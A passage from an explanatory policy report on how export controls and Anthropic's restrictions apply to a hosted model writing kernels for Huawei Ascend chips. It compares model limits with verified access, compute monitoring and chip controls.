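- Help from Americans: US rules restrict Americans from helping China make advanced chips. They don't generally stop an American from programming a finished chip, unless the work serves a prohibited purpose such as weapons development.
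- Use of Chinese chips: Blablová and Rahman describe US controls as effectively blacklisting Chinese AI hardware anywhere in the world. A company that works with Ascend chips may therefore take a legal risk even outside China.

It is much less clear how these rules apply when a hosted model writes an Ascend kernel for a foreign customer. The customer receives new code, but no chip or existing program has crossed a border. Anthropic's own limits cover this case even while the legal question is open.

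The US government has shown that it will use export controls to restrict access to a hosted model. Its order of 12 June applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to RUSI. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order as the first time the administration had required a company to restrict one of its models. But the order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not create a general rule about kernels.

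China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to the news site AsiaOne, they include technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters. We can't say whether the list also covers kernels or compilers. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it should not affect the Ascend kernels that DeepSeek has published, but it could affect unpublished kernels.

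### Alternatives to limits on the model

Other measures look at the customer, the amount of computing or the hardware instead of the text of a request.

| Measure | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits based on the target chip | Requests for kernels on Ascend and similar chips | Rivals that use NVIDIA chips or another AI model |
| Verified access | Customers who can't show who they are or what they do | Approved customers who misuse their access |
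| Monitoring of large compute use | Big training runs on rented chips, whatever the code | Private data centres, uncooperative countries and small runs |
| Controls on chips alone | Direct sales of advanced chips | Smuggling, remote rental and chips made in China |

Verified access would help people whom the chip signal wrongly flags. A university could prove its identity, describe its Ascend project and get the full model. Anthropic has no published programme of this kind for AI development, and it mentions only cyberdefence and biology in its plans for wider access to Fable. For Opus models, Anthropic says it also considers "account trust signals" when refining its classifiers, which is a limited step in the same direction.

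Deciding whom to trust is difficult. Unlike a hospital that studies viruses, many AI researchers compete with Anthropic or may later join a company that does, so Anthropic would be judging its own potential rivals. RUSI's commentary raises the question of who sets such tiers, on what published criteria, and how a rejected applicant can appeal. An outside body could make those decisions more fairly, though it would need enough technical knowledge to assess the projects. Small groups and independent researchers might still lack the paperwork to qualify.

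Monitoring computing power addresses the dual-use problem more directly, because a frontier training run differs from a student's project mainly in size. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies check who their large customers are, keep records of their use and cut off those who break the rules. Billing records and basic technical data can probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it has used. They can't show what data the customer trains on or whether it has tested the model for dangers.

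Monitoring would catch the Shenzhen company that rents chips in Malaysia if the Malaysian cloud company took part. Heim and colleagues therefore consider international adoption essential, since customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. Monitoring would do little about a Chinese developer with its own Ascend chips in its own data centre, which is the case Anthropic's kernel limits address best.

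President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. By the estimate above, LongCat-2.0's training took about a tenth of that. A lower threshold would catch more such runs but also require reports from a larger number of ordinary companies. Better kernels wouldn't help a developer stay below the threshold, because they speed up the operations without reducing how many the training needs.

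If only chips were controlled, researchers would face no limits on what they can ask a model. Chip controls also address the larger bottleneck, the supply of chips, which a coding model can't manufacture. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while NVIDIA legally delivered roughly a million GPUs to China. Less than half of the chips that SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, made on one advanced process reportedly worked, compared with 90% at its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

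Chip controls don't stop a developer from getting more out of the chips it already has. If better software made 200,000 chips do three times as much work, the effect would be similar to adding 400,000 more. Limits on AI help with kernels are meant to prevent that, but they can work only while the restricted model is clearly better than the alternatives.
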